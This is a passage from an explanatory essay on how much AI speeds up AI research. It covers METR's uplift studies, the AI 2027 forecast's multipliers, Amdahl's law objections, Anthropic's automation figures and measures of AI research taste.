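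One possible reason is that AI makes work feel easier. Some developers in the trial said working with AI took less effort, and most kept using Cursor afterwards. Becker and colleagues could not establish whether developers were knowingly trading speed for ease.

METR has since relied more on surveys, while cautioning readers about the results. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. Median estimates of how valuable AI made their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable across three versions of the question.

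Speed can rise far more than value because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends seven and a half hours on her usual work and half an hour getting AI to build a dashboard that would have taken her ten hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 17.5 hours, so she is 2.2 times as fast. If the dashboard is worth only as much as an hour of her usual work, the value of her day's output has risen by about 6%.

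This also makes the second trial harder to interpret. Developers might never have done some of the tasks they withheld by hand. Leaving those tasks out hides a large time saving, but perhaps a smaller gain in value.

Respondents remembered a 1.3-times gain in value in March 2025, during the first trial, in which developers were slower with AI. Both results could be true, since the two groups were mostly different people doing different work, but 1.3 is also close to the speedup the trial's developers wrongly believed they had.

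METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of another two. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity and not in value. METR had too little information about the others. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking they had corrected their estimates because they knew about the first trial, but they may have overcorrected.

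Records of actual work can overstate how much AI helps, because people give AI the tasks that suit it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated a time savings factor of 1.5 to 13 for seven of its technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code in January. METR therefore treats these figures as a soft upper bound on true uplift.

There is too little evidence to set a standard discount for self-reported uplift. METR knows of only one study, the first trial, that has compared a survey with an experiment for the same people and the same measure. Developers in that trial believed their speed uplift was 1.25, but it was measured at 0.84, so their belief was about 1.5 times too high. Dividing the survey's highest median for value, 2, by 1.5 gives about 1.3. But that discount comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, and it may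 be much too large or too small for somebody who runs several agents in 2026. It is also a discount for speed, while the survey figure is for value.

### Uplift in the AI 2027 forecast

The trials measured people using an assistant, but AI 2027's first milestone is an AI that does the coding itself. An assistant can slow an expert down even if it could do many of the same tasks alone, because the expert has to explain the task and check the result. So the 19% slowdown is very weak evidence about when a superhuman coder will arrive.

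The first trial bears more directly on the speedup that the forecast assumes before the superhuman coder arrives. Even if AI gave no speedup until then, Lifland's median date under the benchmarks-and-gaps method would slip by less than two years. The actual error is probably smaller, since METR believes that developers had become faster with AI by early 2026. The first trial therefore doesn't refute AI 2027, but it is a good reason to doubt any date that relies on what developers say about their own speed.

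Lifland told AXRP that the forecast's uplift values for the later milestones also came from surveys, along with rough calculations. The team asked, for example, how much slower research would go with a tenth of the computing power for experiments, and how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's. Researchers may know more about these things than developers knew about the effect of a new tool. But they too had to imagine a situation they had not been in, and nobody has checked their answers with an experiment. The trial does not show whether such answers would be too high or too low.

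Lifland gave feedback on the design and drafts of METR's first trial. In the interview, Filan told him that METR could hardly measure uplift any more because nobody wanted to give up AI. Lifland called this "really sad". He had hoped a later version of his model could rely much more on uplift, both as a trend to extrapolate and as a way to judge how capable an AI has to be to automate coding.

Lifland's main alternative was METR's time horizons, but he thought their set of tasks was basically saturated. People were also giving up on building new benchmarks because hard ones are difficult to make. Lifland said forecasters ought to have a more reliable trend as AI gets closer to automating research, but that all the particular trends looked "a bit rough". He hoped for better ones within a year or two. Filan said METR was still trying to measure uplift.

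## From faster coding to faster research

The developer trials measured how quickly people finish coding jobs, but the later dates in AI 2027 depend on how quickly a whole company finds better algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only about 5 times faster.

### How the forecasters got to 5

The 100 is a round guess. The forecasters started from the 30-fold speed in the definition of a superhuman coder and raised it because the company would also have 30 times as many coders, all as good as its current best. Writing code would then take almost no time, but waiting for experiments, discussing the results and deciding what to run next would take nearly as long as before.

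To estimate the effect on research as a whole, the forecasters listed ways a company could change its research once coding took almost no time or effort. They guessed a speedup for each and multiplied the guesses.

| Change | How nearly free code helps | Guessed speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible priorities | The company can put all its chips behind one team for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | Teams have the labour to redesign experiments so that they need fewer chips | 1.2 to 2 |
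| Less waste | Agents look for bugs before each run, watch it, and stop it once the result is clear | 1.2 to 2 |
| More elaborate experiments | One run can test several variables or rule out more alternative explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity | The agents are copies of each other and share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The first change matters most. A company normally spreads its chips over many projects. If it gave its best team all the chips instead of a fifth, that team would work only about 1.5 times faster, because many chips would be underused while the team wrote the code for its next experiment. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment would be ready almost at once, so the team might work nearly 5 times faster.

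Multiplying the middle of each range gives a little under 6. The forecasters' simulation gave 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. They settled on 5, which they say is only a guess, after considering what the list leaves out. A superhuman coder would probably help a little with choosing experiments and could build better training environments, both of which point to a higher number. The number could be lower if people run out of time to think sooner than the forecasters expect, or if there are bottlenecks they don't know about.

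One of their results suggests that this method overestimates the total speedup. When they extended the list to the superhuman AI researcher, the speedups multiplied to 417. They thought this was too high and gave more weight to two other methods, which both gave about 25.

A survey they cite gives similar evidence. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of everyone at the company, each working 30 times as fast. On average, the employees expected AI progress to go about 5 times faster. The interviewers also asked about separate gains, such as better debugging and smaller experiments, and multiplying those answers gave about 14, almost three times the direct estimate. If the list for the superhuman coder is too high by the same ratio, 5.8 becomes about 2. The survey covered only five people, who were imagining a different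 workforce, so 2 has no better support than 5, but it is a reasonable value to test the forecast with.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, also gives 2 under a simple assumption. It gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If a share *f* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the speedup of the whole is

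1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding. At 100 times the speed, the coding takes 12 minutes. The other 20 hours remain, so she finishes the week's work in 20.2 hours, about twice as fast as before. Instant coding would save her only another 12 minutes.

| Share of the work that is coding | Speedup if coding goes 100 times faster | Speedup if coding takes no time |
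|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 81% | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 97% | 25 | 33 |

To reach 5 simply by coding faster, a company would need coding to make up about 81% of its research work.

Epoch AI's interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) suggest that the real share is lower. Six stressed that planning and coming up with hypotheses are extremely important, though these seemed to take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Some accounts implied that an AI that could implement well-defined experiments and fix errors would take over half of a researcher's working hours.

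Owen did not time anybody's work, so the estimate of half is an impression. AI 2027 also counts running and monitoring experiments as implementation. People who work on large training runs described this as a significant job of its own, so for them the share could be well above half. One of the eight interviewees warned that the effect on research might be much larger or smaller than the share of hours suggests.

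Others doubted that researchers could hand over these hours without losing something. Two said researchers may need to know the details of the code to understand their results. One of the two thought that, in work nobody has done before, writing the code yourself is how you learn which decisions it involves and where to look when something goes wrong.

When asked to look five years ahead, two interviewees predicted that by 2029 agents would carry out experiments from a plain-language description. OpenAI's research agents were already doing some of this in 2026, though often with human help. Their predictions now look closer to the truth than that of the participant who called a 20% to 50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound.

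However, Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument for a speedup of 5 does not require coding to make up 81% of today's hours. Amdahl's law describes doing the same work in less time, and most of the gains on their list come from doing different work. If half of a team's experiments would have failed and better checking prevents those failures, the team learns about twice as much from each week of experiments. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 2 for a company that starts with half its hours on coding, but the company would reach 5 if its researchers also learned 2.5 times as much from each remaining hour. Nobody has measured whether nearly instant coding can make experiments that much more informative.

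### Newman's objection

Newman applied Amdahl's law to the whole forecast in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He wrote that engineers often run into the law when they try to make a system just twice as fast, whereas AI 2027's multipliers eventually reach 2,000. Speedups that large are possible only if AI accelerates practically every part of the work. Besides running cycles of experiments, companies collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, test for safety, and try out new models informally to see how they feel to use.

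Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a version of this objection in their supplement. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no help with implementing them, which takes half of researchers' time. Progress could still more than double if the AI chooses much better experiments. Newman thought this argument treats progress as a simple product of two factors, when research has many parts and strength in one cannot always make up for weakness in another. He also pointed out that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably learn long after it can implement them.

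His second point is the stronger one about the fivefold speedup. The AI in the example is good at choosing and bad at implementing, the reverse of a superhuman coder. The example may show how a later AI could get past the law, but it does little to explain why automating coding would make research 5 times faster.

In the comments, someone suggested that the law might favour AI, because people may be especially slow at some part of research. Newman answered with an example of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. In his example, AI is far better than people at 150 of them, somewhat better at 40, and no real help with the last 10. Those 10 are at least 1% of the work, so progress can go at most 100 times faster.

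Greenblatt replied that this cannot happen once the milestones arrive, because each is defined by the AI's weakest necessary skill. A superhuman coder has to beat every research engineer at all engineering tasks, and a superhuman AI researcher has to beat human researchers at whatever would otherwise hold the work back. Even if the AI researcher were only as good as people at Newman's last 10 activities, it would still do them 30 times faster, and the ceiling would rise from 100 to 3,000.

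Lifland confirmed that he and his co-authors meant the milestones to include everything that a company's researchers and engineers do to improve AI's research abilities, though he thought data collection should probably count separately. In another comment, one of the forecast's authors said a superhuman AI researcher could be worse than people at a few activities, as long as it still does the best researcher's job 30 times faster overall.

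Newman accepted that his argument rested mostly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. But the reply is a much better defense of the 25x speedup than of the 5x speedup from a superhuman coder. By definition, a superhuman coder does only the engineering, so people still do the rest of the research and Amdahl's law still applies. Greenblatt conceded this, though he doubted it would change the forecast much.

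The reply also implies that a superhuman AI researcher will take longer to build, because it must be good at nearly everything that goes into building AI. Greenblatt suggested that Newman's real objection was to the forecasters' estimate of 1.5 to 10 human-only years between the first two milestones, or to the 5. Newman agreed that this was a fairly good description, and he thought 1.5 to 10 years was unreasonably short for such a broad definition. Greenblatt thought that AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected somewhat slower progress after the first milestone, with a substantial chance of much slower progress.

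### What depends on the 5 and the 25

Both multipliers feed into the calculation that turns the four human-only years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher into calendar time. Each small part of that distance takes its human-only time divided by the uplift at that point. The forecast assumes that uplift rises exponentially, so if it starts at *a* and ends at *b*, the time in calendar years is

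4 × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

| Uplift at superhuman coder | Uplift at superhuman AI researcher | Calendar time for four human-only years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0.4 years |
| 2 | 25 | 0.7 years |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 years |
| 2 | 10 | 1.0 years |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 years |

The first row is AI 2027's case. The forecast's median of 0.3 years is slightly shorter, mainly because it includes a 15% chance that no more work is necessary.

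The table partly supports Greenblatt's view. If uplift starts at 2 instead of 5 but still climbs to 25, the superhuman AI researcher arrives about four months later. That would move AI 2027's date from summer to late 2027, well inside the forecast's interval. But if uplift stays at 2, the step takes two years, five times as long as in AI 2027's case. The forecast therefore depends more on whether uplift keeps rising as the AI learns the rest of a researcher's job than on whether it starts at 5.

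So the 25 matters at least as much as the 5, and the forecasters reached it in two main ways. In the first, they imagined every employee working 30 times faster. They estimated a gain of only 7 times from this, because the employees would have no more computing power for experiments than before. They multiplied that by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for everyone being as good as the company's best researcher. Then they roughly halved the result because nearly all the workers would be copies of one another, which gave 26.

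The second way started from the five employees' direct answer of 5. The forecasters doubled it to convert from AI progress as a whole to algorithmic progress, multiplied by the same 2.5, and got 24.

The forecasters were surprised that the two results agreed so well. Part of the agreement comes from using the same figure of 2.5 in both, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The 90% intervals, 8 to 139 and 5 to 112, better show how uncertain the forecasters were. At the low end of the second interval, a superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress no more than the forecast expects a superhuman coder to.

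### What other forecasters expected

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people how likely such an acceleration was. Eight had experience of AI research or of forecasting AI, and 10 were "superforecasters", who have very good records of forecasting on general questions.

The survey asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the old pace. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the chips and its algorithms also halve the chips needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

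This is close to what AI 2027 expects from a superhuman coder, because making algorithmic progress 5 times faster makes overall AI progress about 3 times faster. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

The participants also gave probabilities assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Both groups thought that a score above human level on RE-Bench would give them little information, since many expected it by 2027 anyway. The experts gave a threefold acceleration a probability above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

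Most participants did not expect AI that does well on month-long research projects to triple the pace of progress before 2029. The deadline explains part of this, because an acceleration that started late in 2027 would have little time to produce six years' worth of progress. METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was small, and some participants seem to have understood the question differently.

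### Anthropic's measurements of its own research

By 2026, AI companies had begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

That 80% is a share of code, not of research work, so it is not comparable to the 81% that Amdahl's law requires for a speedup of 5. If Anthropic's staff used to spend half their time coding, and Claude took over 80% of that without needing any of their time, their work would go about 1.7 times faster. But reviewing Claude's code does take time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had become the constraint inside the company, and Anthropic itself called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

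Kwa uses similar reasoning to work out what a rise in code output implies about researchers' uplift. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and review, faster coding can raise output only until people spend all their time on that other work. If the other work used to take half their time, code output can at most double. If output more than doubles, either coding used to take more than half their time, or people put less thought into the extra code and it is probably worth less. The second possibility fits the GitHub data, in which pull requests rose much more than releases. Kwa presents the analysis as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree with it.

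In September, Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work using internal records such as Slack messages. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. No area it measured had reached AL5.

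These are Anthropic's own figures. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for producing them and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

The index also measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the work goes. Suppose the percentages are shares of working hours, with 26% led by Claude, 64% shared and 10% left to people. If the work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times faster. If the shared work also went twice as fast, the speedup would be 2.4. To reach 5, the shared work would have to go more than 6 times faster. So the index is compatible with anything from a modest speedup to the fivefold speedup that AI 2027 expects from a superhuman coder.

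In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Daniel Paleka argues that a company can gain a lot by shortening the time between a researcher's idea and its result, even if its AI could not carry out a research project alone. He therefore considers measures of autonomy the wrong way to judge acceleration. An AI that works out what the researcher meant, checks the code, runs the experiment and flags odd data would provide much of this gain. Paleka thinks companies can train AI for these jobs without new discoveries in machine learning. If he is right, uplift could reach 2 or more while people still make all the important decisions.

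METR (2026) reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic had also cited a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's own work had shown how poorly people judge AI's effect on their work.

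Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could remove anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

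The Indian Express reported from this assessment that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. That would put the company roughly on AI 2027's schedule, in which the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027. But the reported doubling and AI 2027's multiplier may not measure the same thing, because Anthropic's progress could also speed up if the company hired more people or bought more chips.

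## Research taste and how the forecast values it

In AI 2027, uplift can climb from 5 to 25 only if AI also gets better at choosing experiments. Lifland told AXRP that if AI progress accelerates very quickly, research taste will probably be the cause, because better taste gets more out of the same chips.

Suppose Ingrid and Paul work at the same company, and each gets enough chips for 20 small experiments a quarter. Each experiment tests one idea for making training cheaper. Six of Ingrid's ideas work and two of Paul's do, and the improvements are about the same size. Then Ingrid's taste is three times as good as Paul's. He could match her with three times the chips, if his ideas kept working at the same rate.

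Ingrid's advantage could come from having better ideas, from knowing which ideas will fail before she uses chips to test them, or from interpreting results better. Lifland also counts setting the overall direction of research as taste.

### What a percentile of taste is worth

AI 2027 measures an AI's taste by comparing it with the company's own scientists. In January 2027, two months before the superhuman coder arrives, OpenBrain's Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering. But its taste is only at the 25th percentile, so three quarters of OpenBrain's scientists choose experiments better. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least median taste.

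A percentile gives little information about speed unless one also knows how much researchers differ. AI 2027 put the company's best researchers at about three times the median. The AI Futures Project's newer model, from December 2025, assumes that taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. Each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by about 1.5.

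In the model, AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The table shows how the company's average taste changes if the AI takes over those researchers' decisions and everybody else carries on as before.

| AI's percentile among researchers | AI's taste | Company's average taste, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.75 | 1.04 times |
| 50th | 1.0 | 1.12 times |
| 90th | 1.7 | 1.6 times |
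| 99.9th | 3.7 | 3.4 times |

By these figures, Agent-2's taste would speed up research by about 4%. Most of the gain comes when the AI overtakes the company's best people, so the forecast depends much more on how fast AI moves up the scale than on where it stands in January 2027.

Oscar Davies nonetheless challenges AI 2027's evidence for the 25th percentile in *AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports, Part 3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He examines one of the two papers that he says AI 2027 uses to support its description of Agent-2. In that study, experts in language processing judged research ideas without knowing which came from people and which from an AI, and they rated the AI's ideas as more novel but less feasible. Nobody tested whether the ideas would work. The AI generated 4,000 ideas, of which only 200 were not duplicates, and it could not reliably pick out the best.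 People also chose the topics, and Davies thinks that choosing them may be half the difficulty.

Davies is right that the study does not show an AI with the taste of a 25th-percentile scientist. An AI that cannot tell its good ideas from its bad ones would waste most of its experiments, however novel the ideas are. But AI 2027 was predicting the abilities of an imaginary AI almost two years ahead, which no existing study could have confirmed. The percentile was a guess, and the citation makes it look better supported than it was. Davies's post covers only one of the two papers, so it doesn't show that AI 2027 had no relevant evidence.

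### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

Lifland told AXRP that research taste improves through a feedback loop in the December 2025 model. An AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, which counts in the model as more research effort. That effort adds to the research stock, the total research done so far. A larger stock makes software more efficient, so the same chips produce a better AI, which has better taste.

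Two numbers determine whether this loop accelerates. Both use orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten.

- β is how many orders of magnitude of research stock it takes to gain one order of magnitude of software efficiency. If β is 2, the company needs 100 times as much accumulated research to make its software 10 times as efficient. A higher β means that new improvements get harder to find more quickly.
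- M is how many orders of magnitude of research effort the company gains from each order of magnitude of software efficiency. If M is 1, software that is 10 times as efficient produces an AI whose taste is 10 times as good.

To see how they interact, suppose AI already makes all the research decisions and the company gets no more chips or coding labour. Let *R* be the research stock, *S* software efficiency and *T* taste, and set all three to 1 at the start. The definition of β gives

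S = R^(1/β)

and the definition of M gives

T = S^M = R^(M/β)

With chips and coding fixed, research effort changes only with taste. The stock grows by the amount of effort, so

dR/dt = R^(M/β)

Dividing both sides by *R* gives the growth rate, R^(M/β − 1). As research accumulates, this rate rises if M is greater than β, falls if M is less than β, and stays constant if they are equal.

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 2 and the company starts at a pace that would double its research stock in a year if taste never improved. With β at 2, doubling software efficiency takes a fourfold increase in the stock, so each doubling needs four times as much new research as the one before.

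If M is 3, each doubling of software efficiency also makes research taste 2³ = 8 times as good. The next doubling requires four times as much research, but the company works eight times as fast, so it takes half as long as the last one. If M is 1, taste only doubles, so the company works twice as fast and the next doubling takes twice as long.

| Doubling of software efficiency | M = 3, above β | M = 2, equal to β | M = 1, below β |
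|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1.4 years | 2 years |
| Second | 6 months | 1.4 years | 4 years |
| Third | 3 months | 1.4 years | 8 years |

With M at 3, the equation gives infinite efficiency after two years, which is impossible because software efficiency must have some limit. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a similar model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, with one number, *r*, in place of M/β. Progress in that model accelerates if *r* is above 1, but returns worsen as software approaches its limits, so the acceleration eventually ends.

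With M at 1, progress slows but never stops. A real company would probably also be buying more chips, which could keep progress fast even with M below β.

The AI Futures Project's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. With Lifland's settings, taste alone produces accelerating progress in 38% of the model's simulations. In the median case, each doubling of uplift takes about 20% longer than the last. In the original AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

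In the simple equation, the ratio of one doubling time of taste to the previous one is 2^(β/M − 1). A ratio of 1.2 means M is about 0.8 times β, and a ratio of 0.7 means M is about twice β. So the project's median M/β is now less than half the value implied by AI 2027. The project attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how fast AI gets better at taste. AI 2027 had inferred that rate by working backwards from the guess about human-only years between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher.

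### Where M comes from

β has some basis in history. Lifland told AXRP that the model simulates AI progress from the early or mid-2010s, which allows the project to choose a β that fits what happened. There is no such record for M, because until recently AI had no research taste worth measuring.

The project therefore splits M into two estimates. One is the gap between median and top researchers, which comes mostly from surveys. The other is the number of standard deviations of human taste that an AI gains with each order of magnitude of software efficiency. The project bases that rate on how fast AI has passed through the human range on measures of other skills.

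With a gap of 3.7, each standard deviation is worth about 0.18 orders of magnitude of taste, so M is about 0.18 times the number of standard deviations an AI gains per order of magnitude. An AI that gained five would have an M of about 0.9.

Small errors in either estimate can put M on the other side of β. In the median case, M would reach β if AI gained taste about 26% faster than the project assumes, or if the best researcher in a thousand were worth a little over five median researchers instead of 3.7. Survey respondents could easily be that far off, since even people at AI companies can't observe what a colleague would have achieved with the same chips and different choices.

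A more basic objection is that taste may not be a single quantity. Choosing a problem, choosing the next experiment and deciding whether to trust a result are different skills. An AI could be better than every human at tuning a training run and still be poor at recognising that a line of work is a dead end. People would still have to make that judgement, and the AI's average taste would overstate its contribution. The model's single measure of taste would work only if the different skills improved roughly together.

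A percentile may also mean little even when it measures one skill. A researcher with a long list of successes may have good taste, but may also have had more chips, better colleagues or more luck. The project has some support for the shape of its curve from a survey of 12 people, who thought taste grew by about the same factor per standard deviation near the top as it did over the whole upper half. But the sample is tiny and covers only human researchers. Beyond the human range, the same curve implies that an AI three times as far above the median as the best researcher in a thousand would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 51. Nobody has seen taste that good, and it may not exist if even an ideal researcher can't predict most experiments.

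The borrowed rate comes from skills that can be scored, because a forecaster needs a score to measure how fast AI passes through the human range. Skills with a good score are also easier to train, so AI has probably moved through them faster than it will move through taste. If so, the project's M is too high. M could instead be too low if companies find a way to train taste directly.

Anthropic gives a reason to think taste matters less than this model implies. It says that ideas that change the field are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. People who choose the direction could then oversee far more work even if AI never developed good taste. This would support AI 2027's early speedup from coding but weaken its feedback loop, because if good choices add little to everyday research, the gap between median and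 top researchers is small, and so is M.

Another response is to avoid estimating taste separately from software engineering. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does this in a model adapted from the AI Futures Project's. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI R&D is late 2032. The paper suggests that current trends would probably still produce extremely powerful AI without the superhuman taste that the original model relies on. This forecast needs fewer guesses, but it cannot show whether the period after automated coding will be as short as in AI 2027.

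### Anthropic's next-step comparison

In the AXRP interview, Lifland called how fast AI's research taste improves the most important number for a fast takeoff, and said that it "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least." He suggested testing how well AI predicts experimental results or comes up with ideas, and expected AI to be good enough for such tests soon, if it wasn't already. AXRP published the interview in August 2026 but recorded it when Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was new. Several tests have come out since the recording.

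Anthropic published one of them in June. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour that led the work astray before it got back on track. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

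There were 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic picked moments at which it already knew the human choice could be improved, so these percentages do not mean that Mythos Preview has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says this makes the test unsuitable as a like-for-like comparison. Given that selection, 64% is not especially high, because the model failed to improve on a known detour in more than a third of cases.

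Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose Mythos Preview also won 20% of those. If half of a researcher's decisions were detours, the model would win about 42% of the time overall. It would win more than half the time only if over two thirds of the decisions were detours, which seems unlikely for a skilled researcher.

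The judge, a Claude model, may also be biased towards the kind of suggestion that other Claude models make. The result on strong moments suggests that it doesn't always favour Claude, but a smaller bias could still matter. The judge also had information only about how the researcher's own path had turned out. No one ran the steps the models proposed, so the judge had to estimate what they would have led to.

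The comparison between models is more useful because they all faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. A gain of 13 percentage points in about five months is evidence that AI is getting better at choosing next steps. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain. The choices were also small, made within an investigation that a person had already decided to pursue. Anthropic still considers people better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust.

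### Judging proposals and predicting results

A test of larger decisions gave a less encouraging result for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, counting the preference of experienced safety researchers as the correct answer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Almost all the other models were statistically close to guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of agents.

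Baig and colleagues' method for making the answers shows how difficult it is to rank taste at all. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each group separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference matched that of others only 53% of the time. Keeping only revised preferences in which the researcher was strongly confident raised this to 68%. The 77% figure also required a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs.

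Even experienced researchers agree reliably only about the clearer cases. Some of the disagreement came from misreading a proposal, and some came from different views on whether a technique would work. A researcher's percentile for taste would therefore depend a good deal on who was judging. Taste may still be a meaningful idea, since one proposal may produce much better results than another even if experts cannot tell in advance. But the disagreement makes survey answers about the gap between researchers a weaker basis for M.

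Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how well each proposal answered it. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test cannot give a reliable trend.

Other researchers avoid the problem of expert disagreement by testing predictions of experiments that somebody has run. *TasteVal* (2026) is a benchmark that compares the experimental taste of AI with that of human experts. The paper explains that a researcher who can predict a result accurately does not need to run the experiment, and can use the chips for one whose outcome is uncertain. In the earlier example, Paul would run far fewer than 20 experiments if he could tell in advance which ideas would fail.

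Predictions of experiment results can't be perfect, because two correct programs for the same experiment can give slightly different scores. But AI does have some skill at it. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models chose the better of two ideas more often than chance. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether models can predict how a training run will go from its settings. They predicted loss curves, which show how a model's errors fall during training, much better than failures or reward curves, which show how well a model does as it learns from feedback on its attempts.

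This unevenness supports the objection that taste is not one quantity. The paper points out that researchers are least likely to write up reward curves and failures, so models have had less chance to learn about them. An AI might therefore have good taste about the early stages of training, which have a large published record, and poor taste about the later stages, where much of the knowledge stays inside companies. The companies have their own records, though, and *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* found that a small model trained on fewer than a thousand logged runs matched Claude Opus 5 on loss curves.

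*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) also found that experience with past experiments helps models judge new ones. It used more than 2,600 records of experiments from nine research settings, which took over 171,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Giving a model knowledge from past experiments improved the match between its ranking of new ones and their actual results by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In a test where AI chose experiments over several rounds with a fixed budget, knowledge from the same setting raised the best improvement it found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

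Across 13 language models, adding this knowledge sometimes helped more than switching to a different model or letting the same model reason for longer. This is some evidence against the December 2025 forecasting model's assumption that taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general. If taste depends largely on having seen the results of many experiments, an AI company could raise it quickly at first by using its old records. After that, AI would need new results, which take chips to produce. Taste would then improve only as fast as the company could run experiments, unless lessons from old ones kept applying to new kinds of AI. Knowledge from other settings gave nearly three quarters of the gain that knowledge from the same setting did, which suggests that many lessons do carry over, at least between the nine settings in the study.

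None of these results can replace the project's estimate of M, because a 13-point rise in next-step comparisons or a better ranking of experiments cannot be converted into progress per chip. *TasteVal* uses a more suitable unit, the "compute multiplier", which rises when a researcher makes better use of a compute budget. Estimating M would require measuring that multiplier for a series of models and comparing its growth with growth in software efficiency over the same period.

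## Whether research skills can be trained like coding skills

AI learned to code from an enormous number of examples and from practice tasks that a program can mark. A company trying to train an AI to have better research taste has far fewer of both.

### How a model learns to code

Language models first learn by imitation. A model predicts each next word or part of a word in a huge amount of text, and the training program adjusts the model to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. After training on many millions of code files, the model can write plausible code.

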